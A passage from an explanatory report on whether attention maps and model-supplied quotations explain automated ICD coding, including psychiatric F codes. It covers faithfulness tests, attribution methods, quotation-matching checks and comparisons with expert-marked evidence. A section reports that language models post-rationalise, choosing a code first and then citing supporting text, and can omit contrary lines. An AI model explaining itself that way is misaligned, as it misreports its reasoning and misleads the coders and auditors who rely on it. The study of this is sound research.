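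Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word with only a few close neighbours, as CAML's does, than when a recurrent network passed information along the whole text. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. The problem therefore seems to come less from attention than from how the encoder processes the words beforehand.

### The reply

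Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Wiegreffe had co-written the paper that introduced CAML. The pair found the correlation results convincing and focused on the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each text, which gives a lot of freedom when a review has 179 words and the output is one number. Finding another set of weights also does not make the original set wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

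They proposed four tests and ran them on several datasets, including the two MIMIC tasks. One test fixes all the attention weights at the same value. If the model does just as well, it doesn't need attention for that task, and there is no point debating whether the map explains its predictions. The model did as well on two news datasets but not on the diabetes task. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between runs. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the variation that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

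For the third test, they imposed the recurrent network's attention weights on a simple model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
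| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple model performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent network's weights mark words that are useful beyond that network.

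The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which corrects the flaw in the original experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The distance ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. One adversary for diabetes matched the original F1 of 0.775 at an average distance of 0.41, and one for anaemia reached 0.942 at 0.48. Two coding programs could therefore be equally accurate and produce quite different maps of the same note. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful interpretation.

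Wiegreffe and Pinter put more weight on the diabetes result, where a simple model guided by the adversary's weights scored 0.503, against 0.753 with the original weights. The comparison is not clean, because this adversary was more extreme, at a distance of 0.65, and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. On anaemia, the adversary kept its accuracy and guided the simple model as well as the original weights did. They treat anaemia as an outlier, partly because its adversary had not moved as far as the others. But anaemia is one of only two clinical tasks in the study, so their reply is stronger for diabetes than for hospital notes in general.

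Their most lasting point is that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. If plausibility is enough, it doesn't matter that other rationales are possible, and the right test is to ask people, as Mullenbach and colleagues did with a physician. If the explanation must be faithful, Jain and Wallace were right to ask for something close to a unique one. A plausible highlight is enough for a coder checking whether the note supports F32.0, but a developer who wants to know why the program keeps assigning that code needs a faithful one.

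### Why a bright word may not be the cause

By the time a coding model computes its attention weights, each word's vector already contains information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. A word's typical contribution to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

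Nine-tenths of the content of the vector under a bright "mood" may therefore come from other words. Still, the word itself remained the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and much of the rest came from close neighbours. This suggests that a bright word is usually a fair guide to the text around it, and that shading phrases or sentences is safer than shading single words. But Brunner and colleagues used texts averaging 58 tokens, and in a long clinical note a vector's content can come from many more places.

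In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that by the middle layers a word's vector no longer closely resembled its starting vector, and they conclude that attention between words is not a meaningful idea at that depth. Brunner and colleagues also saw the direct resemblance fade, in their case after the fourth layer, but with a trained conversion step they could still recover 93% of the words from the last layer. The word's identity therefore survives in an altered form, mixed with a lot of other information.

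Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores. They did not measure how often this happened, but it means that a reasonable-looking map is weak evidence that the model is working as it appears to.

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A large weight can therefore fall on a vector close to zero and add almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that this happens routinely inside BERT. Earlier researchers had wondered why BERT gave heavy attention to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, most of that apparent importance vanished, because the heavily weighted vectors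 were short. For ordinary words they found almost no relation between weight and length, so a reader cannot tell from the weight alone which words had long vectors.

Length, like weight, has no sign, so neither shows whether a passage counted for or against a code.

Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than an attention step's vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same result. In BERT, those vectors have 64 dimensions. The same algebra applies to label-wise attention, where a summary of 2,000 word vectors with 768 dimensions each does not determine the weights that produced it. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's, whose alternative weights kept only the final probability the same. It does not answer Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that the model still computes one particular set.

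### Other ways to score the words, and what they cost

*Order in the Court* (2021) cites the researchers Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods are already designed to measure a word's influence. These attribution methods have drawbacks of their own.

Gradients need the least computation of the alternatives, since one backward pass through the network, which takes about as long as another run or two, scores every word for one code. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a word is a large one. *ICE* (2026) compares attribution scores with random choices of words in seven language models. The scores did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English settings that used deletion. Most of those failures came from gradients, which put the most importance on function words at the start of a sentence. Attention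 was also uneven. Its highlights beat random ones 86% of the time for a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 44% of the time for the older GPT-2 on film reviews.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. This requires one backward pass per step, often dozens, and a choice of what counts as blank. The improvement over a single gradient can be large. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of ranking the internal parts of language models by how well the top-ranked parts reproduce the model's behaviour. A single gradient multiplied by the input did about as well as integrated gradients on grammar tasks, but on addition it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 1.20.

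Deleting one word at a time is the most direct method, but it needs a run for every word and misses evidence that the note states twice, because removing either mention changes little. Methods that delete many combinations of words, such as LIME and SHAP, handle repetition better. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that they need several hundred thousand runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

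A note with words deleted is also unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining scores as faithful if they predict the effect of altering the input and the alterations are of a kind the model was trained to handle. Ordinary deletion often fails the second condition. In *ICE*, deleting words made explanations look more faithful on short texts than the other way of altering them did, but for most models the reverse held on long texts.

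Attention rollout still uses attention weights but combines them across all layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) assign half of each word's weight to the word itself and distribute the other half according to attention, because transformers add each layer's input back to its output. They then multiply the layers together to estimate how much of each input word reaches the last layer. In a small six-layer model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the correlation with deletion scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with a larger pretrained model, the correlations with gradients were both poor, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

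Rollout needs little computation. Attention flow, a variant that treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes how much could pass through, did about as well in the six-layer model, but the number of steps it needs grows with the fourth power of the text length. By the growth rates that Abnar and Zuidema give, a 12-layer model and a 2,000-token note would need about 48 million times as many steps for flow as for rollout. Rollout also leaves out the output, as *AtMan* notes, so on its own it would draw the same map for every code. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximation, not a record of what the network's vectors do.

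Other methods combine attention with other information from the model. Relevance propagation distributes the final score backward through the layers so that the shares always add up to the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent review, lists it and rollout as standard methods for transformers. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), combining gradients with attention generally works better than using attention alone.

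None of these methods is a gold standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. Human approval does not show that an explanation is faithful either. On the sentence task in *ICE*, an explanation's match with human highlights had almost no correlation with its faithfulness.

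### Large language models

The 2019 experiments used networks with one or two attention steps. A label-wise coder still has an identifiable last step, whose weights are shown on the map, but a language model that writes out its codes does not. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights for every token the model writes. Someone has to choose which of these 672 maps per token to show or how to average them.

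Studies from 2026 mostly strengthen the critics' case. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small language models. Two performed no differently, one seemed to get slightly worse, and in the fourth, gains and losses cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, so these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence has a gap, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart but looked for its effects over much longer distances.

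*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Average attention on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not, and attention on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The averages alone could not have shown whether the model obeyed.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) explains why a head's attention weights may not show what it adds to the output. In each head, one set of numbers determines which positions supply information, and another determines what the head adds to the output. The paper gives the example of two heads that help answer a question about a passage on the Eiffel Tower, where the answer is the name Yuki. One head has a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing towards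 "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 there and contributes strongly.

Their score multiplies the weight by the effect on the answer, the same product as the contribution column in the four-chunk example. They tested it by disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in an eight-billion-parameter model, and the model's score for matching the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. When they instead chose the heads with the best existing attention-based method, the model's score fell only to 0.292.

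Much of that gap came from how the older method summarised attention. A version of the new method that used only the attention weights lowered the score to 0.148, and in one larger model it beat the full method. Gema and colleagues found that attention alone was often a decent guide, but not consistently across models.

Circuit-level analysis of this kind takes little compute, with one run per test question, but it requires a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors of commercial models rarely give. It mainly produces a list of heads that matter for a type of task, which a hospital would still need to turn into highlighted words for a particular note. The score also counts only a head's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effect through later layers.

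### What a map can support

Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test and Serrano and Smith's comparison with random removals contradict the critics' broadest claim, that attention weights are arbitrary. Attention points to useful text more often than chance would. It does this most reliably when the encoder mixes little context and when a few words are nearly enough to determine the code, as with diabetes. A coder can reasonably use a map to decide where to start reading.

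The map cannot show that the program assigned the code because of the highlighted words, that those words counted in favour of the code, or that the rest of the text did not matter. Each of those claims needs an experiment on the model. For a single note, someone can remove or rewrite the passage, run the program again and check whether the code changes. For the program as a whole, the developer can compare it with a version that has equal attention weights, and retrain it from several starting points to see whether the maps stay the same.

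Developers of label-wise coders could fix the missing sign with little extra work. The program already has the values it needs to calculate each word's contribution, as in the four-chunk example, and it could shade text that raised the probability in one colour and text that lowered it in another. A word's colour would still partly reflect its neighbours, because the model mixes context into each word's representation.

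## The case for quoting evidence that a person can check

A coder deciding whether F32.0 belongs in a record needs to see the passage that justifies the code, and so does an auditor who opens the record two years later. Neither has much use for the model's internal numbers. On a third view of attention maps, software should therefore quote the note, whether or not the quoted words influenced the model's prediction.

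Anyone with the note and the coding rules can check whether a quotation appears in the note and whether it justifies the assigned code. An attention map describes a calculation inside the model, so only someone with access to the model can test it.

### Training on passages that coders marked

Coders can mark such passages by hand, and a model can then be trained on the marks. Sen, Ye and colleagues (2021) did this in *From Extreme Multi-label to Multi-class* for pathology reports, which describe tissue samples and mostly need only one or two codes. Two coders read each of 39,000 reports, assigned codes and marked the phrase behind each code. If their marks overlapped, the combined phrase became the reference; otherwise, a senior coder decided. This produced about 66,000 marked phrases. Agreement between pairs of coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged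 from 0.61 to 0.69, so professionals differed noticeably even on this fairly factual text.

The system consists of two separately trained networks. A sentence tagger goes through the report and picks out the sentences that matter for coding. A classifier then takes each of those sentences, together with a short "reason for visit" entry, and assigns one code. The classifier has an attention step, and its training penalises any gap between the attention weights and the coders' marks:

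J = J_c + λ Σ_t (a_t − m_t)²

J_c is the usual penalty for a wrong code, a_t is the attention weight on word t, and m_t is 1 if the coders marked that word and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much the marks count.

Suppose a coder had marked only "low mood" in the four-chunk note. The squared differences between the original weights (0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06) and the coder's marking add up to about 0.51, mostly because "low mood" has too little weight and "sertraline" too much. With weights of 0.85 on "low mood" and 0.05 on each of the others, the sum is 0.03. Training to reduce this sum therefore moves weight from the drug to the symptom.

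Supervision raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.89, while adding the reason for visit raised it from 0.77 to 0.89. Sen and colleagues present interpretability as the main benefit of the marks. The classifier receives only the chosen sentence and the reason for visit, so other sentences can affect the code only by changing which sentence the tagger picks.

The evidence can still be wrong or incomplete. Sometimes the tagger picked the wrong sentence but the classifier still assigned the right code, and the evaluation counted this as a success. In the published example, the code was D22.71, a mole on the right leg or hip. The words with the most weight, "melanocytic" and "nevus", were the same ones the coders had marked. They support the diagnosis of a mole, but the sentence doesn't mention a leg. The location presumably came from the reason for visit.

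A psychiatric version would need coders to mark thousands of notes that hospitals seldom share. One sentence would also often be too little evidence for an F code.

### Proposing a code, then checking the pair

*Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (Yang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, LLM-Codex, that avoids the marking. GPT-4 proposed codes for intensive care discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, and a much smaller network checked the proposals.

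The program cuts a summary into segments, and GPT-4 lists the codes it finds in each. GPT-4 then attaches the proposed codes to individual sentences. It outputs only a code and a sentence number, so it cannot misquote the note. The smaller network, called the verifier, scores each sentence against the code's official description. It was trained on the codes that hospital coders had given to the whole summary and on GPT-4's pairs of codes and sentences. For each code, the verifier picks the sentence with the highest weight and accepts the code only if that sentence's score is positive.

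The table shows how the steps changed the results for the 50 most common codes, with 1,000 summaries for training.

| Steps included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes codes | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 also attaches sentences | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| The verifier checks the pairs | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Requiring a supporting sentence for every code alone removed many wrong codes. The verifier removed more and reduced recall only slightly, though about four in ten of the remaining codes disagreed with the hospital's. LLM-Codex's advantage was largest where examples were scarce. On rare diseases its micro-F1 was 0.30, against 0.17 for the best earlier model. On common codes, with all 8,066 training summaries, it only matched existing methods. Scarce examples are also a problem in psychiatry, where the best model of Ortega and colleagues failed on four rare codes.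 But LLM-Codex gives only one sentence per code, and GPT-4 tended to miss codes in long sentences full of medical terms.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, applied a similar idea to the full American code list of more than 70,000 entries. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, extracts phrases that matter for coding and rewrites each as a query, so that "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". A search program collects candidate codes for each query. GPT-4o then reads the note, the extracted evidence, the code descriptions and some of the coding rules, and rates each candidate as supported, possible or not supported. The system keeps the codes rated supported or possible.

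On MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III notes in which professional coders marked evidence, the search found about 467 candidates per note. A ranking step cut these to 49, and the verification step cut them to 10. Across the three steps, precision rose from 0.01 to 0.11 to 0.48, while recall fell from 0.73 to 0.62 to 0.53. The final F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the best competitor.

KREL's verification is less independent than LLM-Codex's because KREL uses the same model to extract the evidence and judge it, and that model may misread a sentence the same way both times. Chen and colleagues also didn't systematically measure whether the extracted evidence supported the codes, and they want people to validate the output before anyone uses it. The ethics statement of *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), a study that used MIMIC-IV notes, also requires human validation of every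 code before use.

### Asking a language model for a quotation

With a single prompt, a general language model can assign the codes and quote the words in the note that support each one. Because the model generates the quotation, it can get the words wrong, so a separate program has to align the quotation with the note.

The program first searches the note for the exact text of the quotation. If that fails, it may ignore differences in capitalization, spacing and symbols, or allow the quotation to skip some words with an ellipsis. A match gives the position of the passage, which the software can highlight in context. If there is no match, the program can flag or reject the code.

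Older models often failed this check on long records. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict from a young child's records whether the child would be diagnosed with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both conditions have F codes in ICD-10, but the models were not asked to assign codes. The records averaged more than 100,000 tokens, and an explanation passed only if all five of its quotations matched the notes they cited.

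GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, had a pass rate of 18.7% for autism and 8.9% for ADHD when it was given the whole record. If the five quotations failed independently of each other, the autism rate would mean that about 72% of individual quotations were right. When a search program first selected the relevant passages, the pass rates rose to 58.3% for autism and 73.1% for ADHD. Clinical notes are hard to copy, according to Li, Burre and colleagues, partly because they contain many abbreviations and specialised terms.

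Newer models copy text much more accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions about American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and required a verbatim quotation for every clinical claim. Eleven models attached a matching quotation to at least 90% of their claims. All 1,065 quotations from Anthropic's claude-opus-5 matched, nearly all of them character for character. Guidelines are edited prose, so the same models may do worse on psychiatric notes with typing errors and private shorthand.

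### What an exact match catches

Checking that a quote exactly matches the note takes little compute, and a person can understand the result without knowing anything about the model. The check catches only some kinds of errors. The examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | Example | Does an exact match catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Words that appear nowhere in the record | Yes |
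| Altered quotation | "severe low mood" where the note has "low mood" | Yes |
| Wrong note | A line from an admission three years earlier | Only if the program searches just the relevant note |
| Wrong person | "treated for bipolar disorder", from a sentence about the patient's mother | No |
| Lost negation | "psychotic symptoms", from "no psychotic symptoms" | No |
| Partial support | "low mood", offered for F32.0 | No |
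| Quotation chosen after the decision | Any real passage | No |

Looser matching lets more errors through. If the note reads "has had no manic episodes", a check that allows ellipses will accept the quotation "has had … manic episodes". Showing the coder the whole sentence, as LLM-Codex does, is a simple safeguard.

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a treatment note supports the services on a bill. Ordinary program code applies the fixed rules, such as the maximum number of times a service may appear. A language model then judges whether the note supports each item, contradicts it or lacks required information. A verdict of support or contradiction counts only if the model supplies at least one quotation that appears word for word in the note. Without one, the system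 records that it could not reach a decision.

Hölter and colleagues tested four models that ran on local computers, using 36 short German cases that they had drafted with an AI model. The check rejected 21 of about 630 verdicts, and 19 of those 21 had been correct. In one case, the note expressly stated that an examination had not taken place. The model correctly judged that this contradicted the bill but gave no quotation, so the system treated the case as undecidable. Such rejections do little harm if a person then reviews the cases. The check is also easy to pass, since a single matching letter or digit is enough, and they acknowledge that it shows only that the words are present, not that they are relevant.

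### A real quotation that proves too little

Most of the newer models' problems came after the matching step. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each quotation supported every point of the claim it accompanied. The judge agreed well with two human raters on a sample of 70 cases (kappa above 0.8). The table shows six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims that the source supports after a further search |
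|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Irrelevant quotations were rare. Claude-opus-5 had 2 among 645 claims with quotations, but for 399 claims the quotation covered only part of the claim. Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, and quoted a passage that recommended the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks. Less often, the claim made a recommendation stronger than the source did or applied it to more patients.

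The last column shows how much of the gap came from choosing poor quotations. A second program searched the sections the model had read for passages supporting the whole claim, and usually found them. Claude-opus-5 also wrote longer sentences than gpt-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support in full, but it scored lower at every sentence length. Telling the models explicitly that the quotations must support every point helped most of them but didn't close the gap.

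A diagnostic code combines several claims. F32.0 requires a depressive episode that is mild and is not part of a recurrent depressive disorder, which has a separate code. The quotation "low mood most days" supports only some of this. A busy coder could easily see that the quotation is real and relevant, accept the code and not notice that nothing in the note supports "mild".

Listing a code's requirements in the prompt may help models notice when a note lacks required information. In the billing study, the notes lacked some required information for 14 billed items. When the prompt listed the requirements for each service, the four models together spotted the gap 44 times out of 56, compared with 29 times without the list. The list did not consistently improve the final decisions on whole cases, partly because of the quotation check. For a depressive episode, the list would include how long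 the symptoms have lasted and how severe they are. The model could then quote the note for each requirement it supports and leave the others blank. That would be more useful than a single quotation for the whole code, because a quotation cannot show that something is missing from a note.

Quoted evidence can also be relevant without being sufficient. One of EviGen's example explanations quotes a family history of ADHD to support a high predicted risk. That history is relevant to the risk, but a coder could not assign a child an ADHD code on the basis of a brother's diagnosis. Li, Burre and colleagues also warn that readers may trust a fluent, well-cited explanation that is wrong, a form of automation bias.

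### Quotations chosen after the decision

A model may choose a code first and then find text in the note that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, calls this post-rationalisation. Its example is a system that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from that knowledge, and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it isn't faithful because the answer did not depend on the document.

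Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to stop it from post-rationalising. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers to the models they started from, on four sets of general questions. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the trained agent post-rationalised more, by three percentage points.

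Some developers have the model give its evidence before its answer. The billing prompt requires the quotations, the missing information and an explanation before the verdict. A prompt for MIMIC-IV discharge summaries in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) has the model locate the relevant text and then assign a value from that text alone. This order is sensible, but the model processes the entire note before it writes anything, so an early leaning toward a diagnosis may still determine which lines it quotes.

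One good quotation can justify a diagnostic code even if the model found it after choosing the code. A human coder may also recognise depression at a glance and then go back to find the sentence that documents it, and that sentence still justifies the code. This defence is weaker when the note contains evidence on both sides, as psychiatric notes often do. A model that looks for support after choosing a depression code may quote "low mood" from the history and leave out "mood normal since admission" from the examination. Both lines are in the note, but a coder who sees only the first has no reason to look for the second.

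Asking the model to quote the strongest passages for and against each code would address this directly. The billing system partly does this, since it requires a quotation for a contradiction as well as for support. The prompt could also go to a different model, whose answer would not be biased toward its own earlier decision.

### Coding products launched in 2026

Companies are already selling coding software built on language models. In August 2026, Oracle Health, a large supplier of hospital record systems, added code suggestions to its AI assistant for American clinics. Jasmine Pennic (2026) reports in *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* that the software analyses the conversation between clinician and patient and suggests charge codes on the clinician's order-entry screen. The clinician can edit each suggestion and must confirm it before submission.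 These are codes for billing the clinician's services, not F codes. Because the suggestions come from the conversation, any supporting quotation might come from a transcript, and would help an auditor only if the transcript or the same information stayed in the record.

AKASA, an American billing software company, launched a product for hospital inpatients in October. The product codes a stay without human involvement in under 90 seconds after discharge, using models that the company trains further on each hospital system's data, according to Fred Pennic's *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (2026). It also looks for gaps in the documentation and missing secondary diagnoses.

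The feature summaries in these two launch reports don't mention quotations, so users may or may not see any. Quotations would serve different readers in the two products. With Oracle's software, the clinician who was in the room can check a suggestion from memory. Nobody checks AKASA's codes before the bill goes out, so a quotation would be useful only if the system stored it with the code for an auditor to find later.

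## Do the highlighted words drive the code and match expert evidence?

A hospital that shows its coders an attention map needs to know whether the model's code depends on the highlighted words and whether a professional coder would have marked the same ones. Since 2023, several groups have measured both on records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. None of these texts is a psychiatric record, although some of the patients had F codes.

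### Deleting the highlights, or keeping only them

Researchers usually score faithfulness by editing the note and running the model again. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls when they delete the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when they delete everything else.

Comprehensiveness = p(whole note) − p(note without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency = p(whole note) − p(highlighted words alone)

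If the highlighted words drive the code, deleting them should greatly lower the model's predicted probability for that code, and keeping only them should lower it little. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop and sufficiency measures the second, so good highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The table applies both scores to the four-chunk note, where the depression code has a probability of 0.85. The differences come from unrounded probabilities.

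| Highlighted chunks | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low mood" | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.95 | −0.11 |
| "sertraline" | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.88 | −0.04 |

Highlighting both chunks gives the best comprehensiveness in the table, even though deleting "sertraline" alone raises the code's probability. A good score for a set of words therefore doesn't show that each word in the set supported the code.

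The single-chunk scores also don't add up to the score for the pair. After "low mood" is deleted, "sertraline" is the best evidence left, and deleting it too lowers the probability from 0.66 to 0.38. Deleting one chunk at a time can miss evidence that matters only when other evidence is absent.

These figures again assume that the vectors of the remaining chunks stay unchanged, which would not hold in a transformer.

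### What three coding models lose

Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They measured the fall in accuracy across the whole list of codes, rather than in the probability of one code as in the example above. For the full list of ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, they measured accuracy as the share of each model's eight highest-ranked codes that the hospital had also assigned.

| Model | Whole summary | Only the 200 most-attended tokens | Summary without those 200 tokens |
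|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| LAAT | 69.0% | 60.5% | 18.7% |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |

The top 200 tokens made up between 13% and 17% of the text. LAAT and PLM-ICD kept most of their accuracy with only these tokens, and their accuracy dropped severely without them. This is good evidence that heavily weighted text matters to these two models. CAML did better without its top 200 tokens than with only those tokens, so its decisions evidently rest on more of the note than the highlighted words.

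PLM-ICD's performance fell less than LAAT's when its top tokens were deleted. Li and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on medical text helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore come from either a robust model or a poor map. They compared the three models only with each other and did not delete 200 random tokens as a control. A smaller test in *CoLa-ICD* did include a random control, using a five-token window.

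The size of the loss depends on the measure. In their main text, Li and colleagues report that keeping only 200 tokens lowers PLM-ICD's performance by 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full list. Their appendix shows a loss of about 10% for the full list by the measure in the table above. Micro-F1 for that list falls by 20%, from 58.3 to 46.6.

The appendix precision scores for the 50-code list are hard to trust. When 96% of the text remains, CAML's precision on its top five codes falls from 63.5% to 49.8%, but its micro-F1 falls only from 71.2 to 69.5. The unedited summaries may have been scored differently. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 on this list falls only a little, from 73.4 to 70.1.

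### Experts against attention, and a cut-off that decides the result

To test plausibility, Li and colleagues built a dataset from 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. An annotator with a medical degree saw each summary with the hospital's codes and highlighted every word, phrase or sentence that supported each code. The annotator marked 5,391 spans averaging 5.4 tokens, or about 36 spans for 15 codes in each summary.

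They then compared these marks with the tokens that had the highest attention weights for each code, and with quotations from Gemini 2-Flash, a Google language model. Gemini received the summary and one correct code at a time, and had to copy out the passages that supported that code. The table shows the results for 64 summaries. The scoring ignores a word's position in the summary and counts a repeated word once per code.

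| Source | Distinct tokens selected | Share of expert tokens found | Share of selected tokens that experts marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 18,935 | 61.9% | 26.7% | 37.3 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 120,777 | 56.4% | 4.8% | 8.8 |
| LAAT attention | 121,292 | 50.4% | 3.9% | 7.2 |
| CAML attention | 114,766 | 43.0% | 3.5% | 6.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude from scores like these that attention does not align with human explanations. But the attention models had almost no chance of doing well in this comparison. The annotator marked about 13 tokens per code. A method that had to select 200 tokens per code would get an F1 of only 2 × 13 / (200 + 13), or about 12%, even if it found all 13.

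The appendix confirms that tokens were selected separately for each code. It also shows that the main results, though labeled as using 200 tokens, use the top 10% of tokens in each summary. Counting repeated words once raises the best possible F1 for PLM-ICD from 12 to about 15.7. Its actual F1 of 8.8 is 56% of that maximum, and it also found 56% of the expert tokens. With exactly 200 tokens, its F1 was 8.5.

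The appendix also has shorter cut-offs, for the 50 most common codes and a PLM-ICD trained on 5,000 summaries. The last column is the F1 that a perfect ranking would reach, calculated from the published scores.

| Tokens per code | Expert tokens found | F1 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.6% | 12.0 | about 29 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 8.7 | about 17 |
| 150 | 56.4% | 6.9 | about 12 |
| 200 | 60.5% | 6.0 | about 10 |
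| Gemini's quotations | 46.4% | 31.4 | no fixed length |

Even at 50 tokens, a perfect attention map could not have matched Gemini. According to the figures, Gemini found slightly more of the expert evidence than attention did at that cut-off, using about a third as many tokens. This would help a coder, who would have less irrelevant text to read, but the gap is much smaller than 37.3 against 8.8 suggests.

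The scores that require a token to be in the right place are probably too low for attention. A random 90% of the tokens in a summary should recover about 90% of the marked tokens, but PLM-ICD's most-attended 90% recovered only 33.6%, hardly more than its most-attended 10% did. Either the model gave most of the expert evidence its lowest weights or, far more likely, the positions of the selected and marked tokens don't line up. This misalignment probably affects the position-independent scores somewhat too, since the top 90% recovered only 80% of the expert tokens on those scores.

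Gemini's score depended on how accurately it quoted the summary. In a separate run by Li and colleagues, the F1 was 21.2 when they kept all quotations, including those they could match only to loosely similar passages, and 41.0 when they kept only exact matches. Adding a few human-marked examples to the prompt also helped, raising the F1 for ordinary high blood pressure from 32.2 to 66.4.

They also trained PLM-ICD to attend to the passages that Gemini had picked, but this raised the F1 at 50 tokens only from 12.2 to 13.2. A different kind of model, trained on 5,000 summaries to label Gemini's passages directly, reached 27.0. It scored lower at coding, especially on the less common codes, where the average F1 per code fell from 61.1 to 53.5.

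### How settled the experts' marks are

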